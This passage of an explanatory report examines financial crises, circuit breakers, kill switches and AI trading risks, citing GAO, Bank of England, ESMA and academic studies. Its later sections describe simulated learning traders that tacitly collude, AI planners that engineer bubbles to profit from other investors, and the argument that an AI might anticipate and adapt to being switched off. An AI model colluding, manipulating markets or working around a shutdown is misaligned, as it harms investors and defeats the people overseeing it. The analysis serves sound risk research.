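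Companies cut jobs if they can't borrow elsewhere or wait for lending to resume. A builder that borrows to pay wages before its customers pay may run out of money within weeks. The workers it lays off spend less and may default on their own debts, which causes further losses at the banks. Governments that can still borrow can interrupt this by putting capital into banks and supporting people's incomes. The damage unemployment does to health and politics depends largely on how long it lasts.

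A flash crash is unlikely to cause a depression. A hedge fund can lose everything in ten minutes, but companies don't cancel new factories because of a fall in share price that reverses by the end of the afternoon.

### How the crisis of 2008 went all the way

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 began with falling house prices, which is one reason it spread so far. GAO's *Financial Regulatory Reform*, a 2013 report to Congress, puts the fall at nearly 29 per cent between April 2006 and June 2009. Many homeowners had borrowed most of the price of their homes. Banks had turned these mortgages into bonds, which investors around the world had bought, also with borrowed money. The bonds were so complicated that few people could tell who would bear the losses.

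From mid-2007, that uncertainty made financial firms reluctant to lend to one another. Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, went bankrupt in September 2008. LCH, a London clearing house, still managed to close out Lehman's interest-rate contracts, which had a face value of about $9 trillion, without using up the collateral Lehman had posted. The damage spread mainly through lenders and the markets where they raised money.

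American output fell by nearly 5 per cent between December 2007 and June 2009 and did not return to its earlier level until the third quarter of 2011. Unemployment reached about 10 per cent in October 2009 and stayed above 8 per cent for more than three years. The median family's net worth fell by nearly 39 per cent between 2007 and 2010, although GAO cautions that house prices had been unsustainably high.

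Some of the harm probably lasted much longer than the recession. GAO cites a study of workers who lost their jobs in the 1982 recession. Fifteen to twenty years later, they still earned 20 per cent less than similar workers who had kept theirs. A review of 104 other studies found that people who had lost jobs were more likely to report conditions such as depression and heart disease. These findings are a reason not to treat lost output as the only harm, though they don't establish how many people the crisis made ill.

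Share prices fell more on one day in October 1987 than on any day in 2008. Researchers whose work GAO reviewed still do not count the 1987 crash as a banking crisis, because it never strained the financial system enough to threaten the economy. They exclude the collapse of technology shares in 2000 and 2001 for the same reason.

### Whether it cost 10 trillion dollars

Bostrom and Cirkovic count a loss of $10 trillion as a global catastrophe. Whether the crisis cost that much depends mostly on how long its effects lasted. GAO collected several estimates of how much less the United States produced than it would have without the crisis.

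| Source of the estimate | Period or assumption | Lost US output |
|---|---|---|
| IMF economists | First four years | 31% of one year's output, or about $4 trillion |
| Congressional Budget Office | Output recovers fully by 2018 | $5.7 trillion |
| Studies of earlier crises, applied to this one | Some output never returns | Possibly over $13 trillion |

The highest figure comes from treating a small loss as permanent. Suppose that output stays 3 per cent below its old path for ever, and that each future year's loss counts for 3 per cent less than the one before, after allowing for growth. The total is then

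3% ÷ 3% = 100% of one year's output

American output was $13.3 trillion in 2005 dollars when the recession began. The same 3 per cent loss over ten years, undiscounted, would total only $4 trillion. Economists disagree about which assumption is right, since nobody can observe how the economy would have grown without the crisis. GAO therefore gives a range from several trillion dollars to over $10 trillion, and adds that it is hard to separate the effects of the crisis from those of government policy.

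Losses in the United States alone may or may not have reached the $10 trillion yardstick, but worldwide losses very probably did. World output was roughly $60 trillion a year, so an average shortfall of 4 per cent would have passed $10 trillion in a little over four years, and much of Europe recovered more slowly than the United States.

### Who or what was to blame

Automated trading had almost no part in causing the crisis. The official inquiry, by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), concluded that the crisis was avoidable and resulted from human action and inaction, not from "computer models gone haywire". According to the CFA Institute (2011), only six of the commission's ten members signed the main report. Three others wrote a dissent listing ten causes of their own, and the tenth member, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy. They disagreed about the roles of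 lenders, regulators, investors and politicians, but none of the three accounts treats trading programs as a main cause.

GAO's list of possible causes includes careless mortgage lending, reliance on short-term debt, gaps in regulation and low interest rates. Another cause on the list involves narrow software. Credit rating agencies graded mortgage bonds using statistical models with faulty assumptions. The models could not trade, but many investors and regulators relied on the grades to decide which bonds were safe, which gives some support to the view that authority matters more than intelligence. Still, analysts without models might well have made the same mistake, since many people believed that house prices would not fall nationwide.

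High-frequency traders probably worsened some brief price falls in the autumn of 2008, because they tended to sell along with everyone else when many shares fell together. But shares were already falling because banks were failing, and the crisis would almost certainly have happened even if people had placed every order by telephone.

### The 1930s and the political damage

The worst political consequences of a financial crisis followed the 1929 crash, decades before automated trading. By April 1930, American share prices had recovered about half of their initial losses. The depression deepened as thousands of banks failed over the next three years, and by 1933 about a quarter of American workers were unemployed.

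Germany depended heavily on foreign loans, and a banking crisis in the summer of 1931 made an existing slump much worse. By early 1932 about six million Germans were unemployed. The Nazi party's share of the vote rose from under 3 per cent in 1928 to 37 per cent in July 1932, and Hitler became chancellor the following January. The war he started killed tens of millions, far more than Bostrom and Cirkovic's other yardstick of 10 million deaths.

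The financial crisis that followed the stock market crash probably made Hitler's rise more likely, but the crash alone did not cause the Second World War. The United States and Britain also had severe slumps and remained democracies. Germany's government cut spending while unemployment was rising, and conservative politicians gave Hitler office because they thought they could control him. This history is the best historical support for Kasirzadeh's idea that separate shocks can accumulate into a catastrophe. Even then, civilisation survived, and Germany and Japan were among the world's richest countries within a few decades.

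### The Bank of England's assessments in 2026

Central banks still worry more about borrowed money than about fast trading. In December 2025, according to City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets*, hedge funds had borrowed about £100 billion against gilts (British government bonds). The Bank of England warned that forced sales could trigger more forced sales in a feedback loop.

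A mild version of this happened a few months later. The July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes how hedge funds amplified swings in gilt prices by cutting their positions after war broke out in the Middle East. The market absorbed the sales. The November edition (2026) reports that much the same probably happened in French government bonds, again with little effect on other markets. The Bank remained concerned that a few highly leveraged funds were following similar strategies in several countries. It also thought that the financing of AI companies was linking parts of the financial system more closely, making trouble in one part more likely to spread.

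The Bank of England also estimated in July what would happen if investors lost faith in the profits of AI companies. In its scenario, American shares fall by 45 per cent over six quarters, companies have to pay 3.5 percentage points more to borrow, relative to safe bonds, and the dollar weakens. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points. About 36 per cent of that comes from share prices and about 50 per cent from dearer credit:

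0.36 × 2.2 ≈ 0.8 percentage points from shares

0.50 × 2.2 ≈ 1.1 percentage points from credit

A fall in American shares about twice as deep as the one on 19 October 1987, and lasting a year and a half, would by itself reduce Britain's output by less than 1 per cent. The Bank of England judged that a fall in shares alone was unlikely to threaten UK financial stability directly. The banks also came through its harsher 2025 test, which the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* describes as a scenario in which the economy shrinks by 5 per cent and unemployment doubles.

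In this scenario, share prices fall because investors change their minds about AI profits, not because of how programs trade, and they take 18 months to reach the bottom. Simple trading rules could still speed up part of the fall. For example, some exchange-traded funds promise to double the daily return on a group of shares. A fund with $100 of investors' money holds $200 of shares. If prices drop 10 per cent in a day, it has $80 of investors' money and $180 of shares, and must sell $20 of shares to get back to double. American funds of this general kind hold around $200 billion. If that is all investors' own money and every fund doubles the daily return, the same drop would make them sell about $40 billion of shares that day.

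That is a lot of selling, but far less than the $15 trillion in ordinary exchange-traded funds. The Bank was more concerned that the damage might spread to government bonds. Its scenario assumes that the markets for American and British government debt keep working, and the Bank says the consequences could be more significant if those markets came under pressure. Banks and funds use these bonds as collateral for much of their borrowing, so a slump in bond prices can cause margin calls even for investors who own no shares.

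### A long outage or corrupted records

A more plausible route to something worse than 2008 would be a failure of the systems that record who owns what and move money between banks. In the July report's worst case for cyberattacks, attackers get access to powerful AI models faster than financial firms can fix their software. The same weakness then affects many firms at once, and disruption spreads through payments, trading, clearing and settlement, the step at which shares and money change hands.

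A long outage in the financial system would be bad enough to count as a catastrophe. *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat* (Tronco, 2026) reports a survey of 25 central banks. More than 70 per cent thought that a day without their country's largest payment provider would pose a critical or significant threat to financial stability. The Cabinet Office expects effects across the whole economy from a similar case in the British government's risk register, *Technological failure at a UK critical financial market infrastructure*.

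Banks could make an outage worse by trying to protect themselves. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York modelled a cyberattack that stops one large bank from sending payments. Finextra's *Bank cyberattack could hit whole financial system* reports that an attack on one of the five biggest American banks would affect more than a third of the assets in the payment network. If other banks then held on to their cash out of uncertainty, the missed payments would be worth more than two and a half times the country's daily output. Most of that money would be paid late and would not represent lost output, but a company could still fail if it missed a payment because its customer's bank was frozen.

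Corrupted records are harder to recover from than an outage. After a simple outage, engineers can restart from the last correct record. But if false balances went unnoticed for three days, banks would have made millions of genuine payments based on them, and recent backups would contain the same errors. Restoring the last clean copy would wipe out three days of wages, house purchases and loan repayments. The Bank of England has asked banks and insurers to work through a scenario in which a cyberattack damages settlement data, at three levels of severity. Its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* for 2026 instead concerns the failure of a cloud provider, and the findings are due in summer 2027.

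A crash could also come at a bad time. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* notes that operational failures can amplify financial stress as well as start it, so an outage during a crash could prevent investors from meeting margin calls even if they had the money. The Bank of England said in November that governments have less room to borrow for a rescue than they did in 2008, and Newsit's *ESRB* reports a similar warning in December from the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system. The board ranked cyberattacks as the top threat to that system and worried that several risks might occur together, though it still found the system resilient.

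The usual reply is that the authorities have powerful tools. Central banks can create money to lend to banks, however much debt the government has, and they can buy bonds. In the autumn of 2022, forced sales by pension funds pushed down the price of gilts (UK government bonds), which forced more sales. The Bank of England stopped this by buying about £19 billion of gilts in under three weeks. Exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades, as they did after the flash crash.

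This reply works well for a market crash, where the main shortage is of buyers and cash. It is weaker for corrupted records, because a central bank cannot easily lend through a payment system that is down, and an exchange can cancel false trades only if it can tell which ones are false. Loans also do not rescue a bank that has lost more than its capital. The bank needs new capital, which usually comes from taxpayers if investors will not provide it.

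*Could a Cyber Attack Cause a Systemic Impact in the Financial Sector?* (2018), an article in the Bank of England's bulletin, found no case in which a cyberattack on the financial system had harmed the wider economy, but cautioned that this did not prove there was no risk.

The closest thing to a long test came in 1970, when a strike closed most of Ireland's banks for about six months. People went on writing cheques that nobody could cash, and shopkeepers and publicans accepted them from customers they knew. The economy kept going, and the banks processed the backlog when they reopened.

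Ireland in 1970 had plenty of cash in circulation, and its shops did not depend on card terminals. People in a modern city would find it harder to improvise. In the survey that Tronco describes, 92 per cent of central banks said that offline payments were unavailable in their country or available only in limited forms. A week without payments could leave people short of food and medicine even if the farms, warehouses and power stations were intact. But a payment failure would cause a lasting collapse only if it continued for months in many countries, while engineers failed to rebuild the records and governments failed to hand out cash or ration cards.

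## Whether trading halts and kill switches hold

Exchanges and regulators try to stop a trading failure early, before falling prices lead to margin calls and losses for lenders. They have one set of safeguards for a faulty program and another for a market in which almost everyone is selling, which has proved a much harder problem.

### Stopping one firm's orders

The earliest check happens before an order reaches the exchange. The SEC's market access rule, which Knight Capital broke, requires a broker's systems to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look wrong in price or size. EU rules are more detailed. According to ESMA's briefing of February 2026, a firm must check every algorithmic order against limits on price, value and volume. It must also cap the number of messages its programs send and stop a strategy that keeps repeating itself.

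ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which only give a warning. Firms must have hard blocks because traders can dismiss warnings, as one did at Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022. The trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked $255 billion of it, but the trader dismissed a pop-up warning about the rest, and an execution algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Swedish share prices briefly fell by about 8 per cent. ESMA and national regulators examined firms' checks in 2024 and found that most firms had them, but that practices were "often divergent and not always robust".

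The briefing also covers the fault that ruined Knight. Each small "child" order that an execution algorithm sends may look harmless, so ESMA expects firms to add them up and compare the total with the original "parent" order. That check would have stopped Power Peg as soon as it bought the 1,000 shares a customer wanted.

Firms must test an algorithm before they use it and again after any change that could alter its behaviour. They must also show that their systems can handle twice the heaviest traffic of the previous six months. In its briefing, ESMA warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large change that nobody has tested, which is a particular risk with programs that keep learning. The briefing is not binding, but it mostly explains binding duties.

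If a faulty program gets past these checks, its owner can use a kill switch, which cancels the program's outstanding orders and prevents new ones. EU firms must have one, and those that rent their software must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. Knight lost more than $460 million, at about $10 million a minute. At that rate, stopping the program after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million. But a kill switch helps only if someone uses it, and Knight's staff spent the time trying to repair the router while it was still trading.

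Kill switches can also make things worse when many trading programs fail at once, because a market maker that stops its program also cancels its bids. Order books emptied in much this way in the flash crash of 2010, when firms paused separately. A pause that applies to everyone avoids this, because nobody can sell into the empty book.

### Pausing one share or the whole market

After 2010, US regulators banned stub quotes and introduced price bands for individual shares. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) describes how the bands worked at the time. For most of the day, shares in large companies could trade no more than 5 per cent above or below a reference price, which was roughly the average price over the previous five minutes. The bands were twice as wide just after the opening and just before the close. If the best offer stayed at the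 bottom of the band for more than 15 seconds, or the best bid stayed at the top, all exchanges paused trading in the share for at least five minutes. With a reference price of $40, the lower limit for Accenture would have been $38, so it could not have traded at a cent.

In 2010, buyers stayed away partly because they feared their trades would be cancelled afterwards. The bands reduce the need for such cancellations, but exchanges still cancel trades that are obviously wrong.

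A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all shares when an index falls more than a set amount below the previous day's close. The US exchanges adopted theirs after the crash of 1987 and have had trouble choosing the thresholds. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by exchanges and trading firms, describes this history.

| Adopted | Falls that stopped trading | What happened next |
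|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow, then worth 12% and 19% | Share prices rose, so the same points became a smaller percentage |
| January 1997 | 350 and 550 points, then worth about 5.4% and 8.5% | Exchanges closed early that October after a fall of about 7% |
| April 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% on the Dow | The Dow fell about 9% in the 2010 flash crash without a halt |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% on the S&P 500 | Four halts in March 2020, all at 7% |

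The 1998 rules would not have helped in 2010 even if the Dow had fallen further, because the 10 per cent halt did not apply after 2:30 p.m. Under the current rules, a fall of 7 or 13 per cent before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent at any time closes the market for the day.

A halt interrupts the feedback loop because prices cannot fall further while nobody can trade. It also gives slower buyers time to arrive, but it does not remove anyone's reason for selling.

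### Funds that lost touch with their holdings

The price bands had their first severe test on Monday 24 August 2015, after share prices had been falling around the world. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) records that before the market opened, SPY was already more than 5 per cent below Friday's close and the E-mini had fallen to its 5 per cent limit. Many shares on the New York Stock Exchange then opened late because of the exchange's own safeguards, while the exchange-traded funds that held them were already trading. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that the late-opening shares made up nearly half of the securities the funds held.

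A market maker normally values a fund by adding up the prices of its shares. Suppose that half of a fund's holdings have not opened, and that those shares could be down by anything from 2 to 12 per cent. The uncertainty about the fund's value is then

0.5 × (12 − 2) = 5 percentage points

A cautious buyer bids as if the worst case were true. Dozens of funds plunged far below the indices they were supposed to track, according to *How Can the Markets Best Adapt to the Rapid Growth of ETFs*, a statement by an SEC commissioner.

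Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times that day, and 1,058 of the pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products. That is an average of more than three each, so a single pause was often not enough to steady the price. The late openings were probably only part of the cause, because a large fund of Nasdaq shares also swung violently although all the shares it held had opened on time.

Gerig and Murphy found that funds in the quarter that followed the S&P 500 most closely were 21 times more likely to pause than those in the quarter that followed it least. Funds with the largest drops in waiting orders were five times more likely to pause than those with the smallest. This fits the finding by Brogaard and colleagues that high-frequency traders stop dampening price swings when many shares move together. About four-fifths of the funds never paused, but the bands applied to each product separately, and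 this shock had affected the whole market.

### China's circuit breaker and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A move of 5 per cent in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, paused trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 per cent closed the market for the day. The index fell past both thresholds on the first day. It did so again on 7 January, when trading lasted only 14 minutes, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China’s stock markets?* (2016). After the 15-minute pause, the index's loss grew from 5 to 7 per cent in about six minutes on 4 January and about one minute on 7 January.

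The regulator withdrew the breaker that evening. Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) reports that the regulator's spokesman said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good. There were other reasons to sell. For example, *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, mentions that a six-month ban on sales by major shareholders was expiring.

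BOFIT also notes that the same rule would have stopped trading 20 times in the previous summer. By comparison, the S&P 500 fell 7 per cent below its previous close on 16 days between 1962 and early 2021.

The usual explanation for the speed of the second fall is the magnet effect. An investor who needs cash today and sees that a halt is close will sell at once to avoid getting stuck, and this selling brings the halt closer. In the earlier example, each 1 per cent fall triggered sales of 10,000 shares, and selling 20,000 shares lowered the price by 1 per cent, so g, the strength of the feedback loop, was 0.5. If investors who fear a halt sell another 6,000 shares for each 1 per cent fall, g rises to 0.8, and a new 1 per cent shock grows into a fall of 5 per cent instead of 2.

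*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives the effect from a formal model. A halt forces investors to bear the risk of holding shares while news continues to arrive, so as a halt gets nearer they will hold them only at a lower price. The paper also examines E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that as the market approached a threshold, prices swung more, further falls became more likely and trading grew heavier, as the model predicts. But a market that has fallen 6 per cent is likely to be turbulent with or without a circuit breaker, so it is hard to say how much of this the threshold caused.

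The Chinese evidence is more direct but covers only a few days. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined shares close to their own daily price ceilings. On one measure, the ceiling's pull on prices became six times stronger as the market neared the threshold for a market-wide halt, though only a small group of shares had reached their ceilings. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the breakers delayed the discovery of correct prices and increased volatility.

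### Four halts in March 2020

The current US circuit breakers first halted the stock market during the Covid-19 panic. All percentages in the table are changes in the S&P 500 since the previous close.

| Date | Time of the 7% halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after the opening | −12.2% | −12.0% |
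| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts worked as intended. Exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities on time, every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices then became steadier. The halts were least well coordinated between shares and futures. Staff at the Chicago exchange halted futures by hand after hearing of the share halts on a conference call, which took about a minute, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during these delays. Options exchanges also had to cancel about 5,000 trades that they had reported after the halts began.

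The group found no magnet effect, meaning no rush to sell as the index neared the 7 or 13 per cent threshold. On 11 March the index fell 6.1 per cent but turned back before reaching the first threshold, and on 16 March it came within a percentage point of the second before doing the same. A study by WFE, the exchanges' trade association, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. Investment Executive reports that the study also found wider spreads after the halts.

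This is fairly good evidence against a strong magnet effect in the United States, although both groups represent exchanges that run the system. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, so they are weak evidence of how traders behave when a market falls gradually towards a threshold. Nobody has any data on the 20 per cent threshold, which is the most like China's 7 per cent rule because it would stop investors from trading until the next day.

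It is also unclear how much the halts achieved. Chen told Vereckey that the market showed no obvious signs of dysfunction as it neared the thresholds, and that it would probably have been fine without the halts. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. Share prices kept falling until 23 March, when the Federal Reserve promised to buy as many government bonds as necessary. The halts kept the fall orderly, but a 15-minute pause could not remove investors' reason for selling, which was the pandemic.

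### Markets without a common brake

A market-wide halt requires an agreed price to trigger it and an authority that can stop trading everywhere. American shares have both during normal hours, when computers compare the S&P 500 with the halt thresholds every second. But *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, points out that the coordinated rules do not apply before the opening or in extended hours.

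Currencies trade on many platforms and directly between banks, and no single authority can halt them all. When the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused sterling futures in October 2016, trading continued elsewhere, and the pause may have deepened sterling's fall. Government bonds also trade mainly through dealers and on separate platforms, though bond futures are subject to exchange rules. Cryptocurrency exchanges operate day and night under different rules. If only one halted trading, its customers couldn't sell while the price fell on the others. A loan to a private company may go months without being traded, so there is no current price that could trigger a halt.

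In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, the IMF's Adrian (2026) warned in June that fast automated trading could spread from the most liquid markets into less liquid and less centralised ones. Generative AI lets firms write, test and launch trading strategies more quickly. Adrian thought circuit breakers and kill switches might work less well in private or fragmented markets, but he presented this as a bad scenario rather than a forecast.

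Much of sterling's fall in 2016 and of the yen's jump in 2019 reversed within minutes without a market-wide halt, so the record for currencies is mildly reassuring so far. Government bonds are a greater worry because so many investors borrow against them. A central bank willing to buy has been the most effective check on falling bond prices, as in the British gilt crisis of 2022.

### Whether anyone can switch off AI traders

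In *Agents of change*, a speech at the same conference as Adrian's, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need new guardrails for AI agents, such as a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She thought it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes.

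Existing circuit breakers respond to a fall in prices whatever its cause. A new one would help only if it could act sooner, or stop the faulty systems while letting others trade. For that, exchanges would have to know which orders depended on which model. EU firms already label the algorithm behind each order, but ESMA notes that an ordinary algorithm may be sending the order on a signal from a separate AI system. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently class AI trading as high-risk, so its strictest duties don't apply.

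A kill switch may also have no faulty model to shut off. In a July blog post described by Business Today, Adrian suggested that future flash crashes may come more from many AI systems reacting in parallel to the same information than from coding errors.

In the slides *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) objects that people cannot simply turn AI systems off. Other systems may depend on them, a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents, and the AI might anticipate the shutdown and adapt.

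For trading on an exchange, this objection seems too strong. The exchange can stop matching orders, and a trading program cannot restart it. The program could learn to sell before a halt, but human traders do this too, which is known as the magnet effect. The objection is much stronger for the AI that manages a bank's cash, because the bank might be unable to make its payments if staff turned the AI off in a panic.

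A bank that kept a simpler system in reserve could switch off a misbehaving AI and keep operating. Breeden asked, in the context of cyberattacks, whether key firms should have completely separate backup systems. This would be expensive, and the bank would need people who still knew how to run the backup. Danielsson warns in his slides that automation may remove the junior jobs in which people learn such skills.

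Danielsson would rather have central banks commit in advance to lend or buy when markets reach preset triggers. If a central bank had publicly promised to step in after a 10 per cent fall, it would no longer be worthwhile for an AI system to pursue a strategy that paid off only after a 15 per cent fall. Support would also arrive at once. In 2022 the Bank of England began buying gilts five days after the budget announcement that had set off the worst selling, which would be far too late in a crisis that developed within hours. Danielsson concedes that investors could exploit a badly designed promise. A fund that expected a rescue at 10 per cent might borrow more, and the central bank would then have to support more debt.

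## Whether learning programs and AI agents change the risk

In most trading failures since 1987, the programs followed rules that people had written. The algorithm that sold 75,000 futures contracts in May 2010 took 9 per cent of trading volume because its user had set it to do so. A program that learns finds its own rule by trial and error, so its owners may not know how it behaves in a crash until one happens.

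Trading programs that learn could make markets safer. A program rewarded for selling at good prices might have slowed down in 2010 as the bids disappeared. But it might also learn a habit that no sensible person would have programmed. Firms keep their trading methods secret, so nearly all the evidence comes from simulated markets.

### Collusion without communication

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put two learning programs in an artificial market and ran the experiment 1,000 times. In each round, both programs receive the true value of an asset and choose how much to buy or sell. Some other traders place random orders, while others ignore the news and buy more as the price drops. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the programs' orders and the random ones. The programs cannot communicate, and neither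 receives the other's orders.

The two programs would earn the most together if both limited their buying. Suppose the asset is worth $24 more than its current price, each unit the programs buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| Program A buys | Program B buys | Price rises by | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | $16 | $64 | $64 |
| 6 | 6 | $12 | $72 | $72 |
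| 9 | 6 | $15 | $81 | $54 |

The first row shows ordinary competition, where neither program can gain by changing its order if the other doesn't. The second shows a perfect cartel, where each earns 12.5 per cent more. The cartel is unstable because either program could make $81 by buying 9 units at the other's expense.

People in this position might make a secret agreement. The programs instead used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each action in each situation. A situation in this market consisted of the last price, the last asset value and the current one. With 31 possible prices, 10 possible values and 15 order sizes, the table had 31 × 10 × 10 × 15 = 46,500 entries. After each round the program updated one of them:

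new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the next situation)

At first the programs mostly chose orders at random. Over time they switched to whichever order had the highest estimate.

When there was little random trading, they ended up with about three-quarters of the extra profit of a perfect cartel. They made roughly 10 per cent more than they would have by competing, a gain of $70 a round in the example.

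They had learned a price trigger. Both traded cautiously as long as the last price had moved only moderately for the asset's value, and aggressively if it had moved too far. To test this, Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more heavily for a single round. It gained and the other lost. In the next round both traded aggressively and both lost, and after a weaker second round of this they went back to caution. In the example, breaking ranks earns an extra $9 once, while each round of competition afterwards costs $8. Two such rounds, with profits discounted by 5 per cent a round, cost

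8 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.95² ≈ $14.80

So breaking ranks does not pay. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' inputs, the collusion disappeared.

When there was a lot of random trading, the last price gave little information about what the other program had done, so the trigger stopped working. The programs still made collusive profits because of a bias in how they learned. Suppose a program places a large buy order just as random traders are also buying. The price jumps, the program takes a big loss, and its estimate for large orders drops. It then stops placing them, so nothing corrects the estimate. If the program gets lucky instead, it repeats the order, and more ordinary results bring the estimate back down. Bad luck affects large orders most, so both programs abandoned them and traded cautiously. When the researchers forced one program to trade heavily, the other did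 not react. Dou and colleagues call collusion through the trigger "artificial intelligence" and collusion through the learning bias "artificial stupidity".

Both routes made the market less liquid and its prices less accurate. A less liquid market has a higher g, so this kind of collusion could make a later crash worse. The experiment had no crash, and the harm was a transfer of money from other investors to the two programs.

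The experiment also differs greatly from a real exchange. Collusion weakened as the number of programs rose from four to nine, and a busy market has far more than nine participants. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle into stable behavior. At ten rounds a second during a 6.5-hour trading day, that would take between four months and about 850 years, with market conditions staying the same throughout. Firms can train programs much faster in simulation, but then they have to guess how their rivals' programs will behave. In a March 2025 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues describe the study as a qualitative demonstration that such collusion is possible. They also gave the programs identical algorithms and settings, which made collusion easier, though they do not think collusion required this.

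### Programs that plan a bubble

Such Q-learning programs react to the last round. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) studies speculators whose software also has a planning module, which works out how today's trades will change tomorrow's opportunities. Their market includes trend followers, who buy because the price has risen, and arbitrageurs, who bet against mispricing but have limited money.

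A planner can profit from the trend followers. Suppose it buys 1,000 shares and pushes the price from $100 to $101, paying $100.50 on average. Trend followers then buy, which raises the price by 80 cents, and arbitrageurs sell, which lowers it by 30 cents, to $101.50. The planner sells its shares, pushing the price down to $100.50 and receiving $101 on average. It makes 50 cents a share without any news about the company. It would have lost money if the arbitrageurs had lowered the price by more than the trend followers raised it.

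Several speculators would find this hard to coordinate. Once a large bubble exists, each gains by selling before the others. If no large bubble forms, it is difficult to punish anyone who failed to help create one. The simulated planners overcame both problems without communicating, by learning a more elaborate form of price trigger. When trend following was strong, they converged on creating bubbles and then selling together. In slides for the European Central Bank's forum, Goldstein (2026) describes the result as a crash-like reversal.

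A planner of this kind changes the argument about trading more than collusion does, because it earns its reward from the instability itself. The high-frequency firms of 2010 did not need a crash to make money, and many of them stopped trading when it came. Hall warned in "Monsters in the deep?" that trading programs based on neural networks might learn to amplify shocks because it was profitable.

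This behaviour may also be hard to prosecute. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) calls it manipulation, but prosecutors usually look for intent or communication. Navinder Sarao had software built to place orders he meant to cancel, whereas the owner of a learning program might have told it only to make money.

The simulation's result depends on having enough trend followers with enough money who keep losing without changing how they trade. Real trend followers might give up or run out of money. The simulation also doesn't show what happens when many planners with different methods compete, or when an exchange pauses trading partway through.

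Other models of learning traders give milder results. Aldridge and Krawciw mention one in which learning arbitrageurs with imprecise information sometimes fail to coordinate, which makes prices steadier. Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025) find that a Q-learning trader makes prices more volatile but can still leave other investors better off on average, if they badly want to pass on some of their risk. So learning does not always destabilise markets, and its effect depends on who else is trading.

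### Why a learning program may join a run

The bias that made programs cautious in the collusion experiment can also cause panic withdrawals. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, describes a game in which AI investors each decide whether to take their money out of a mutual fund. Staying is worthwhile if the fund is sound and most others stay, while leaving pays a small but certain amount.

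All the Q-learning investors left the fund, even when its finances were strong. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids all stoves, even cold ones.

A small example shows how it works. Suppose staying in the fund pays $1.20 with a probability of 95 per cent and nothing otherwise, while leaving always pays $1. Staying is worth $1.14 on average, so it is the better choice. A program that has seen only good results might estimate its value at $1.20. If it gives each new result a weight of 20 per cent, one default changes the estimate to

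0.8 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 0 = $0.96

This estimate is below $1, so the program leaves from then on. Once it stops experimenting, it never observes the good results that would raise the estimate. The chance of at least one default in 50 rounds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent, so nearly every program would eventually learn the wrong lesson.

Danielsson and Uthemann expected AI systems to run because they are fast and each has a reason to get out before the others, but these programs ran because they had learned badly. That is less worrying in one way, because giving new results less weight or experimenting more would weaken the effect. In the example, a weight of 10 per cent would leave the estimate at $1.08 after one default. A firm that tested its program against a healthy fund would also notice the problem quickly. It would be harder to notice in a program trained on real market history, where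 there are few crises and nobody can say for certain which sales were mistakes.

### Whether language models herd

Language models do not learn from profits and losses in this way, and they may follow the crowd less than people do. Anne Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve System tested them with versions of a classic laboratory experiment in which each trader gets a private clue about an asset's value, sees how earlier traders have acted, and decides whether to buy or sell. The models relied more on their own clues than human participants had, and so followed the crowd less. They could still follow it when they were instructed to maximise profit and following others was the profitable choice.

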